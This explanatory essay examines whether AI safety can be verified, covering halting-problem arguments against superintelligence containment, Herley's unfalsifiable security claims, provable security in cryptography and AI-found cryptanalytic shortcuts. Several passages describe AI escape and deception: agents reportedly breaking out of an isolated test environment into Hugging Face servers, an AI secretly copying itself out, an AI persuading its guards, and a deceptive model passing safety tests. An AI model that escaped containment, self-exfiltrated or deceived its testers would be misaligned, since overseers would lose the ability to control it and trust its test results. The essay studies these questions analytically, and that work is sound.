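The halting problem is to find one method that takes any program and any input, and always determines correctly whether the program will stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. If one did, called H, someone could use it to write a second program, G. G takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. G then does the opposite, running forever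 if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "runs forever". When G is given its own text, either answer H gives about G is therefore wrong.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turn a question about harm into this one. Suppose there were a perfect harm-checker, which could say of any program and input whether running them would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

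1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that is certain to harm people.

T runs in isolation, so the first step harms nobody. The second step happens only if the first one ends, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether T stops, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so none can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. That strategy would need the harm-checker, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

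The proof doesn't depend on intelligence or hostility. The program that defeats the checker does a pointless calculation and then something harmful. If we replace HarmHumans with "print the letter X", the same steps show that no perfect checker exists for that either. The programs being checked have unlimited time and memory. The checker does too, and it still fails, so more computing power wouldn't help.

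The theorem limits the AI as well. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that any intelligent machine is a physical device, and that under known physics, any computation a device can do could also be done by an ordinary computer with enough time and memory. So a superintelligence couldn't write the perfect harm-checker either, or a program that finds the flaw in every faulty safeguard. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro also argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that even the most powerful AI can't prove a false theorem.

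### One checker for all programs, or a proof for one

The theorem shows that for every checker there is some program it gets wrong. It does not show that all checkers get the same program wrong, which is false. If one checker always answers "harmful" and another always answers "harmless", one of them is right about any given program. For a particular program, people can often find out which.

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing mainly that some programs are predictable even though no procedure can predict them all. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is plainly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that programmers have to make a deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome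 is unpredictable in principle. It grants that Alfonseca and colleagues saw this problem, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs. But it argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't, and that even a very capable AI would mostly want routines that are likely to finish. CSER doesn't claim that AI will be easy to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They say a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. The argument about languages is weak, because programmers write most verified software in general-purpose languages too. The argument about the world is much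 stronger, because proving an AI harmless requires defining harm and describing how the AI's outputs affect people. But the theorem doesn't address that difficulty, because it assumes that harm is given as a routine called HarmHumans.

The 2021 version is more careful than the first. It says that "total containment" is impossible, where the earlier abstract just said containment, and allows that approximate checkers could work with an arbitrarily small error rate. The Max Planck Society's press release was less careful. Its title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, turns a result about a single algorithm that must work in all cases into a claim about what people could do in any case.

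A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid errors entirely. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its checker admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Another option is to block the forbidden action when a program attempts it, which requires no prediction.

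Pérez-Acle also shows that such a checker must fail to approve some harmless programs. In his examples, the forbidden action is opening a safe. One program searches for proof that the checker has approved it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A checker that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, so the program never opens the safe and is harmless. Another program looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the 18th century, is true.

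Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Half of the unsafe ones opened the safe within about six steps, and a test of 128 steps caught every one whose behaviour he could establish. These results are little evidence about a program that an intelligent opponent has written to get past the test, which is the case people worry about. But the operators don't have to accept every program the opponent submits. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a similar limit with a different argument and recommends asking for a proof with each case.

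### When memory and running time are finite

Real computers have finite memory. A machine with *m* bits can be in at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. If it runs a fixed program with no new input, after that many steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. The halting problem for such a machine can therefore be solved in principle, but often not in practice. For a megabit of memory, which is tiny by modern standards, the number of states has 301,030 digits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests designing AI systems to stop within a manageable number of steps, such as 2<sup>80</sup>. A computer that did 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would finish in two weeks.

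The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), applies this to neural networks. A typical network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always finishes. One could in principle check every possible input, but there are about 10<sup>301</sup> possible inputs of 1,000 bits, which is about two lines of text. The paper proposes a method that needs less computation, in which a second program filters the outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Nobody then has to check the network, but the guarantee is only as good as the filter's definition of harm. If developers run the network in a loop so that it acts as an agent, it may never finish unless they limit the number of rounds.

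Perfect checking still takes a lot of computation when programs have a time limit. Pérez-Acle considers programs that may run for *T* steps, and builds one that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. This works only if the checker finishes early enough. He tried eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated all *T* steps was right every time, while the other seven, including one that simulated half of the steps, were always wrong.

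Here, unlike in the case with no time limit, the outcome depends on computing power. A checker that must be right about every program, and may never answer "don't know", needs roughly as many steps as the longest-running program it judges. If it has fewer, somebody can write a program that fools it. But running a program to see whether it does harm also requires an environment where the harm isn't real, and an AI that deals with people will meet situations that its testers didn't simulate.

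Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks that restricting attention to finite machines doesn't really solve the problem of verifying safety. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But he shows that no algorithm can check a safety property across all possible finite systems, or decide in general whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

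That conclusion goes further than the proof. If a program always answers 8 and each new version answers one more than the last, no version will ever answer 7, even though the program never stops changing. So if 7 is the only forbidden answer, the program stays safe. The same rule would make a program that always answers 6 unsafe, and no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it stays safe under that rule. But the program that starts at 8 can be proved safe in one line. An AI that rewrites itself would be vastly harder to reason about, and it may be that nobody can do it, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

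### Why a theorem needs no falsification and its application does

The halting theorem follows from definitions, so nobody has to test it by experiment. If someone announced a perfect harm-checker tomorrow, mathematicians would look for the program it gets wrong. But applying the theorem to a real system requires checking that the system meets the theorem's assumptions, and it may not. For example, Euclid proved that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. If a surveyor measures a very large triangle on the ground and gets more, the proof still holds, but it doesn't apply to that triangle because the ground is curved.

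Whether the theorem's assumptions hold also depends on the AI system. Pérez-Acle suggests asking whether the AI can submit any program with no fixed limit on running time, whether the rule concerns the program's visible behaviour and not just its text, and whether every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. If any answer is no, his main impossibility results don't apply to that system. "Superintelligence cannot be contained" also assumes that containment means predicting harm for every possible program, with no option to refuse the doubtful ones.

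The omnipotence test can instead help designers find an aim or a search that shouldn't be in their system. They have reason to remove it even if the AI could never act on it.

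## Why computer security claims can be tested in one direction only

People also make unfalsifiable claims about ordinary human attackers. A warning that a bank's website is insecure is confirmed if thieves break in and empty an account, but it isn't refuted if no thieves come, because they may come later. Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, worked out the consequences in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, using examples that are mostly about passwords.

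### Three claims and their proofs

Herley divides the possible passwords for an account into a set that will keep it from harm and a set that won't. If a thief guesses a password, it belongs in the second set. No one can ever show that a password belongs in the first, because that depends on everything that happens in the future. Herley calls a set "untestable" if no one can ever observe that something belongs to it. He assumes that people recognise harm when it happens, so he doesn't need to define it.

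Herley's first claim is that a prediction with no time limit can be proved right but never wrong. If the prediction is "A thief will guess this six-character password", the theft could still happen later, however many years have passed. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble.

The second claim is that no observation can refute a statement that some measure is necessary for security. To refute "a password must have at least eight characters to be secure", for example, someone would have to show that a shorter password is secure, and they can't. For the same reason, no one can refute "a password must contain the name of a fish to be secure".

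Herley's third claim concerns sufficient measures, those that make everything that uses them secure. For example, one correct guess would refute the claim that "random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing". If nobody ever guesses such a password but thieves guess many shorter ones, the evidence supports the claim that long random passwords are sufficient, but it is equally consistent with the claim that they are necessary. Anyone can therefore replace "sufficient" with "necessary" and cite the same evidence, and by the second claim, nothing can then refute the new statement.

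A mathematical proof doesn't solve this problem. A proof that every secure password has some property must start from a premise about all secure passwords, and that premise is as untestable as the conclusion. Herley accepts proofs that a measure is sufficient. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a public line, has such a proof, which assumes that a certain calculation is too hard for an eavesdropper. The proof doesn't have to show that this is the only way to share a key.

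### The ratchet

Herley's claims imply that precautions accumulate, which he compares to the turning of a ratchet. A new attack, or even the idea of one, is a reason to add a precaution, but showing that an existing precaution is unnecessary would require a system known to be secure without it.

Computer users, for example, hear that their passwords should be long, different for every account, changed regularly and never written down. Herley found no organisation that supported this advice with evidence of better outcomes. Using a different password for each account does stop a breach at one from spreading to the others. But someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits (4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which one goes where), which is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi. Treating this sufficient measure as necessary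 therefore means requiring users to do something impossible.

Proposals for containing an AI can grow in the same way. Worries about the internet cable, then the guard, then radio signals each add a precaution that nobody can later show to be unnecessary. The only measure that meets every such demand is not building the AI, which is certainly sufficient to avoid being killed by it. The claim that this is also necessary is an upgrade of the kind Herley describes. It may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

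Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable in the long run, takes a similar step. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument premise by premise. He equates guaranteeing permanent safety with writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs from the start for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done that, and he is probably right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. But many bugs harm no one, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that safety will fail.

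In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) thought Herley's ratchet was "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to demand that air passengers take off their shoes than to argue that they needn't, but added that people can still estimate the drawbacks and benefits of different precautions and choose between them. One of his readers pointed out that companies once rushed out fixes overnight for flaws that self-spreading worms could exploit, then returned to their regular schedule when worms became rare. So organisations do drop precautions when they judge a risk small enough to accept, without showing that it is zero. With superintelligence, however, the two sides disagree about the size of the risk.

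### What an attacker can and cannot do

Herley's discussion of the assumptions behind a security proof is the part of his paper that matters most for arguments about superintelligence. Some assumptions are about what an attacker cannot do, such as carry out a certain calculation in a reasonable time, and others are about what an attacker can do, such as obtain the file of scrambled passwords. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption about what attackers cannot do, but no observation will expose a wrong assumption about what they can do, because an attacker who hasn't stolen the file may still steal it next year.

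Claims about an AI can also be tested in one direction only. A single signal would refute "It cannot send a radio signal out of this metal cage." A guard who holds out for a month does not refute "It can talk any guard into anything," since some other argument might have worked. A test can therefore show that someone was wrong to limit the adversary's powers, but never that someone was wrong to add to them. When an argument assumes an unlimited adversary, all its assumptions are about what the adversary can do, so no observation can count against them.

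There is still good reason to overestimate an attacker, because doing so usually just wastes effort, whereas underestimating one can lead to disaster. This reason gets stronger as the possible disaster gets bigger, but effort spent defending against abilities the attacker doesn't have is diverted from defending against real ones.

Somebody also has to notice a successful attack before it can refute a claim that something "cannot" happen. Herley assumes that somebody will. If an AI secretly copied itself to another computer, the claim that it couldn't get out would seem as well supported as before.

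Vague wording can protect either kind of claim from refutation. Herley gives the example of "a sufficiently motivated attacker", a condition that nobody can ever show has been met. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would get through" has the same fault, because any AI that fails can be called insufficiently intelligent. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot compare such wording to the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge.

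### Adding a deadline or a limit

The table takes three common sentences about AI and gives each a deadline or a limit. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | What would refute it | Version with limits | What would refute that |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This safeguard suffices against such an attacker" | One success, unless its defenders reply that they meant a weaker attacker | "These ten testers, using model M, will not get a file out of this sandbox in a week" | One file |
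| "Without this measure we are lost" | Nothing | "Without this measure, AI will kill at least a million people by the end of 2035" | Reaching 2036 without the measure and without the deaths |
| "Some AI will eventually get through" | Nothing | "Model M will get through at least once in 1,000 tries" | 1,000 failures |

A safety claim with a deadline can also be confirmed. If the ten testers fail all week, the claim about them is true, whereas testing can never confirm a claim about all future attackers. But the confirmed claim doesn't cover an eleventh tester or the next model.

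The claim about the measure has a different problem. If governments adopt the measure, what happens by 2036 won't test the claim, because supporters will say that the measure worked and critics will say that it was never needed.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies the halting theorem to the search for flaws. A better search method finds more flaws within a given budget, but any method that must eventually stop will still report "no flaw" for infinitely many programs that have one. Testers can trust that result for programs where they know how far they need to search.

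A recent case from the same paper shows how a test can miss a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment that OpenAI says it had tested and validated. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape, then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape refuted the claim that this environment would hold the agents, but it didn't show that every such environment must fail.

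Some developers already write claims with limits into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks. Running those benchmarks could show that the claim is false. Another example, that a system is "acceptably safe" for summarising documents in approved businesses, can't be tested until someone defines what is acceptable. The paper treats it as a placeholder for more specific claims.

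### Improvement by counterexample

Marcel Böhme, who studies software security at a Max Planck Institute in Bochum, agrees that nobody can guarantee the security of a real system. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, proposes a loop instead:

1. Protect the system with some method.
2. Look for an attack that succeeds anyway.
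3. Repair the system, and also repair the method so that it would catch the most general version of that attack.
4. Go back to step 2.

His best example is seL4, the small central part of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of code and showed that it did not leak information. Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in processor timing, appeared four years later. The proof did not cover such attacks because its model of the system left out this timing. Under Böhme's loop, the researchers would add timing to the model, prove the result again and invite the next attack.

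Counting known flaws is a poor way to measure progress in security, because a system may have none only because nobody has bothered to attack it. Böhme's *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025) suggests using the cost of an attack instead. For years, hackers needed only a few weeks to get round Apple's restrictions on each new iPhone. By 2022, two of them reported that access that had once been enough was now only the start of eight months' work. A company can also offer a reward for flaws, and if nobody claims it, Böhme takes the cost of an attack to be at least the size of the reward. The security claim then has a stated limit on the attacker, measured in money. This works only if people who find a flaw would rather claim the reward than use the flaw in some other way, and an AI trying to escape might not.

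Böhme also says that for every fishing net, some fish will slip through. This is one of Watkins's all-and-some statements, and nothing could refute it. But the loop doesn't depend on it, because if a net had no holes, people would keep looking for one and find nothing, which would waste resources but do no harm.

### Comparing people who do and don't take a precaution

Someone who claims that a precaution reduces harm, rather than that it is necessary, can compare people who take it with people who don't. If those who take it suffer significantly less harm, that supports the claim. If there is no difference, Herley notes, supporters can still offer excuses, some of them good. The precaution may matter only in an event that hasn't happened yet, as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the harm may be too rare to show up in the comparison.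 If an attack hits one unprotected user in a million each year, and a precaution stops it completely, we would expect one victim in a one-year comparison of a million users with the precaution and a million without, and there is a 37% chance of none.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and the difference doesn't appear, the claim is false.

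Such measurements have overturned some established advice about passwords. In 1978, experts recommended including digits and special characters, expecting users to choose something close to random. They also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to check what users chose. According to Herley and van Oorschot, researchers took about three decades to measure the effect and find that the rule didn't work as intended. Another experiment found that when organisations forced users to change their passwords, many of the new ones were easy to guess from the old. In both cases, researchers tested the reason people gave for the rule, so they didn't need to find a provably secure password that broke it. Testers could examine the claim that "no human guard is any use, because the AI would persuade them" in the same way, by measuring how often AI systems persuade guards.

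Some security experts say their field can't work like other sciences because its opponents adapt. Herley and van Oorschot reply that germs adapt too, and biologists still do experiments. *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) argues that falsification is an outdated test of what counts as science. It points out that Popper says little about how to make reliable observations, and recommends instead that researchers observe carefully and check an explanation in several ways. This is useful advice when controlled experiments are too dangerous, but it doesn't remove Herley's asymmetry, which exists because nobody can observe the future.

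### When the catastrophe can happen only once

None of these repairs works directly for human extinction. There is no second group of planets to compare with, and step 3 of Böhme's loop can only be carried out if people survive. Navaie (2026) says in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers can't ethically "test to failure" when the failure could destroy civilisation.

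Direct observation is not enough even for smaller disasters, such as plane crashes. Engineers design aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single plane. Engineers therefore also test the parts and calculate how they might fail together. Navaie doesn't propose the same target for AI, because nobody has comparable data on how often AI systems fail or in what ways.

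Parts of an AI safety system can also be tested, just as a crew can check that the lifeboats float without sinking the ship. Testers can tell a model to try to escape and count how often the alarm detects the attempt. These tests use Herley's remedy because they measure what happens if the AI tries. They don't show how likely it is to try, and a much more capable AI may find routes that the tested one didn't.

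Navaie warns that passing a test may be evidence that an AI is deceiving its testers. Even then, the test can be useful. Suppose an AI is 80% likely to be harmless, 10% likely to be openly harmful and 10% likely to be harmful but deceptive, and that only an openly harmful AI would fail. A pass raises the probability of deception from 10% to 11%, but lowers the probability that the AI is harmful from 20% to 11%.

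Researchers could also do more of the checking that is already possible. In a pilot study, Navaie found that nine of ten alignment papers discussed their limitations, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

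## How cryptography tests claims about an adversary with limited computing power

Nearly all of cryptography, including Diffie-Hellman key exchange, depends on the assumption that some calculation is too hard for an attacker, and cryptographers have worked out how to test such assumptions. The best-known exception is the one-time pad, a cipher that stays secure even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

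### The one-time pad

Suppose an investor wants to send her broker the message HOLD. They have already agreed on a secret key of four random letters, QTBV. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again at A after Z. H (7) plus Q (16) makes 23, which is X. The whole message becomes XHMY, and the broker subtracts the key to get HOLD back.

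An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 456,976 possible keys. The key QTBV turns XHMY into HOLD, FDBN turns it into SELL, and every other four-letter string also comes up exactly once. Because the key was random, trying them all gives her no evidence for one message over another. If she thought beforehand that SELL was 70% likely, she should still think so. As with the bank card's PIN, computing power doesn't help because she has nothing to calculate the answer from.

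This depends on three conditions. The key must be random, because if the investor had picked an English word, the eavesdropper could discard every key that isn't one. The investor must also use the key only once. If she sends SELL the next day with the same key, it becomes IXMG, and since the third letter of both encrypted messages is M, the eavesdropper learns that the original messages also share a third letter. Subtracting one encrypted message from the other removes the key, and with longer texts very few pairs of sensible sentences fit the result. American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had printed some pages of key twice. Finally, the key must stay secret, which depends on physical security and trustworthy staff.

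The guarantee also covers only secrecy. Someone who guesses that the message is HOLD can replace XHMY with IXMG in transit, and the broker will read SELL.

The one-time pad is rarely practical, because the key has to be as long as everything the two people will ever send. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy always requires this. Ordinary systems therefore use a short key for many messages. An adversary with unlimited computing power can break them by trying every key, because only one turns a long message into sensible text.

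### Testing an assumption with a public puzzle

Naor's 2003 paper *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* begins with Alice telling her colleague Bob that she has invented a signature scheme. She says it is secure provided that nobody can forge a signature after seeing many genuine ones. Bob wonders whether this differs from assuming that the scheme is secure.

Naor wanted a way to tell good assumptions from ones like Alice's. He states each assumption with three numbers: the problem's size *n*, the attacker's time *t*, and a probability ε. The assumption is that no attacker running for at most *t* can solve a random problem of size *n* with probability greater than ε. To test it, someone publishes a short puzzle whose solution anybody can check quickly. If the assumption is false, an outsider can show everyone by solving the puzzle.

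Factoring is his main example. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes longer. Nobody knows a practical way to recover two primes with hundreds of digits from their product, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the two numbers and testing that both are prime. A 1977 column in Scientific American offered $100 for the factors of a 129-digit number and estimated that finding them would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers found them in 1994, using about 1,600 computers and a much better method.

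A puzzle with one number can miss a flaw, however. Suppose ε is one in a million and an attacker has a trick that works on two numbers in a million. The assumption is false, but the trick will almost certainly fail on the published number. Naor's solution is to publish a rule that gives every number a short label, with millions of suitable numbers sharing each label. The puzzle is then to find two primes whose product has a particular label. An attacker can try the trick on different numbers with that label until it works, and checking the answer still takes only a moment.

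He then grades assumptions by how much work it takes to check a refutation:

| Grade | What the checker has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Publish a short puzzle and check one answer, even if ε is tiny | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | Publish something like 1/ε problems, so a million of them if ε is one in a million | The problem behind RSA encryption is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Run the attacker's own program and see whether it succeeds | A fast cipher such as AES is secure |
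| None of these | Nobody knows | Knowledge of exponent |

AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, gets a poor grade because an attacker may choose which texts to have encrypted during the attack, and a puzzle fixed in advance can't include those choices. Naor called the search for an equally fast cipher with a better grade the most outstanding open problem his scheme raised. He also admitted that the grades don't reflect how long people have tried to break something, which is the main reason for trusting AES. A solved puzzle also doesn't always refute the assumption as stated, because someone with far more computing power than *t* could solve it by brute force. That would still show that *t* was too low to protect anyone.

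The knowledge-of-exponent assumption gets no grade. Someone publishes two numbers, such as 2 and 8, where the second is the first raised to a secret power (here 3). The task is to produce another pair related by the same power. One easy way is to pick any number *z*, say 4, and raise both numbers to the power *z*, which gives 16 and 4,096. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, which hides the secret power.) The assumption is that this is the only way. More exactly, for every program that outputs such pairs, there exists another, equally fast, that also outputs *z*. This is one of Watkins's all-and-some statements, because to refute it someone would have to show that for some program no such second program exists.

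Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) proposed their own classification after Naor's, in *Cryptographic Assumptions*. They complained that new assumptions were multiplying and were often hard to separate from the systems that relied on them. Their governing principle is that an assumption should be independent of the system it supports. Unlike Alice's assumption, "factoring is hard" meets this standard, since mathematicians can work on it without having heard of any particular messaging app.

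A proof that rests on a well-tested assumption doesn't protect a system that differs slightly from the one it describes. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, give the example of Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point with two coordinates, and the owner checks that both screens show the same six digits. In 2009 a cryptographer published a rigorous proof that this was secure. Nine years later two other cryptographers broke it on all Bluetooth devices by changing the second coordinate to zero in transit, which gave them the shared key a quarter of the time. This worked because the six digits depended only on the first coordinate in real devices, while the proof had assumed they depended on both. The attack took almost no computing power and didn't require solving a hard problem.

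### The energy needed to count through the keys

An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another, and physics sets a minimum price for that. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

*k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), *E* is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The table assumes that moving on to the next key erases only one bit and that testing the key takes no energy.

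| Key length | Number of keys | Least energy to count through them | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.0002 joules | Lifting a grain of rice by a metre |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> joules | Three days of the world's electricity |
| 256 bits | 10<sup>77</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules | The Sun's whole output for 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |

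The middle row may be a surprise, since 128-bit keys are common and governments could pay for three days of the world's electricity. These keys are protected because real computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit. Even if a machine used only a trillionth of a joule per key, trying them all would take about three million years of the world's electricity. A 256-bit key would be protected even if the computer ran at the limit. Cooling that computer to 3 kelvin would cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred, but the search would still be infeasible.

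One weakness of the calculation is that Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything. Nobody has built a reversible machine that could search for keys, but the laws of physics don't rule one out. Even so, a billion machines that each tried 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would still need about 4 × 10<sup>42</sup> years to try every 256-bit key.

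A large quantum computer could also search faster by using Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among *N* in roughly √*N* steps. That reduces 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>, and 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>128</sup>. At a million steps a second, one machine would still take nearly 600,000 years to complete 2<sup>64</sup> steps. Adding machines helps less than in an ordinary search, since a hundred of them finish only ten times sooner.

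The most serious weakness is that an attacker may not need to try every key. The cipher in newspaper puzzles, which replaces each letter with another, has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> keys, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 13 billion years to try them all. But a child can solve the puzzle by hand in an afternoon, starting with the guess that the most common letter probably stands for E.

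### Shortcuts that an AI found

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that cryptographers had designed to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK had already passed two rounds of evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency.

The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that people had missed for over two years and that the AI found in about 60 hours, according to Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026). For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, the attack reduced the work from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>. It took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). At the same speed, the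 old method would have taken about 28,000 years. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but their safety margin shrank. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) puts the security of HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, down from a target of 128. HAWK's designers could have made the keys bigger, but HAWK would then have lost its advantage over its rivals, and they withdrew it a day after Anthropic announced the attack.

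The same model also made an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker. Even at a trillion messages a second, this would take the victim over a trillion years, and the attacker can't shorten that time with more computing power. Aumasson thinks it may be more significant that the AI found no stronger attack, let alone one on all ten rounds.

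### Two hardness assumptions refuted in October 2026

Computer scientists who study how fast algorithms can be have relied for years on assumptions about two problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and searches for two others that cancel it, which takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map with *n* places, and the standard method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Decades of work had produced only savings too small to lower either exponent. The assumptions were that no algorithm could lower them by any fixed amount, however small.

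Both are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solve 3SUM in time proportional to *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> and shortest paths in time proportional to *n*<sup>2.9995</sup>. An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm after an employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on a related problem being hard. It instead produced a fast method for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens (pieces of words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and Claude checked the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

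The algorithm multiplies two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the product are needed. Computing those entries one at a time is slow, and so is computing the whole product. The new method starts from a 1982 algorithm for the whole product and skips every multiplication used only for unwanted entries. This saves a lot of work because many wanted entries share multiplications.

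Researchers had already found ways to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about triangles in networks, in order to show that the triangle problem must be hard if 3SUM is. This matrix method solves the relevant form of the triangle problem. Because the conversion also turns any faster method for the triangle problem into a faster method for 3SUM, 3SUM became easier too.

The improvement has no practical value. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, and saving half of them would take a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. These figures ignore the fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The improvement still refutes the hypothesis, which ruled out every exponent below 2. If its defenders had replied that they meant 1.9, that would have been an ad hoc rescue. Instead, the paper calls the result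 a success for the field and says the hypotheses "were made to be tested". Within weeks, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter proof with weaker exponents.

The refutation also removed support for other beliefs. For example, the fastest known way to check whether any three of *n* points lie on a line still takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, but a main reason for thinking that no faster method exists was that 3SUM also seemed to need about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps.

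It did not refute claims with definite numbers in them, the kind Naor recommends. "Nobody can solve 3SUM for a million numbers in a tenth of the usual steps" is as plausible as it was before. The gap between the two kinds of claim is even wider for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted that October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each about three switches. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time grows exponentially with *n*. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches or conditions, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out more generally that such a bound gives no information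 about any particular size.

A limit on hardware would not have kept any of these hypotheses from being refuted. The algebra behind the 3SUM result had been in print since the early 1980s, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different formulas and failed. The result still required a new idea, and for most problems nobody can prove that a much better method does not exist.

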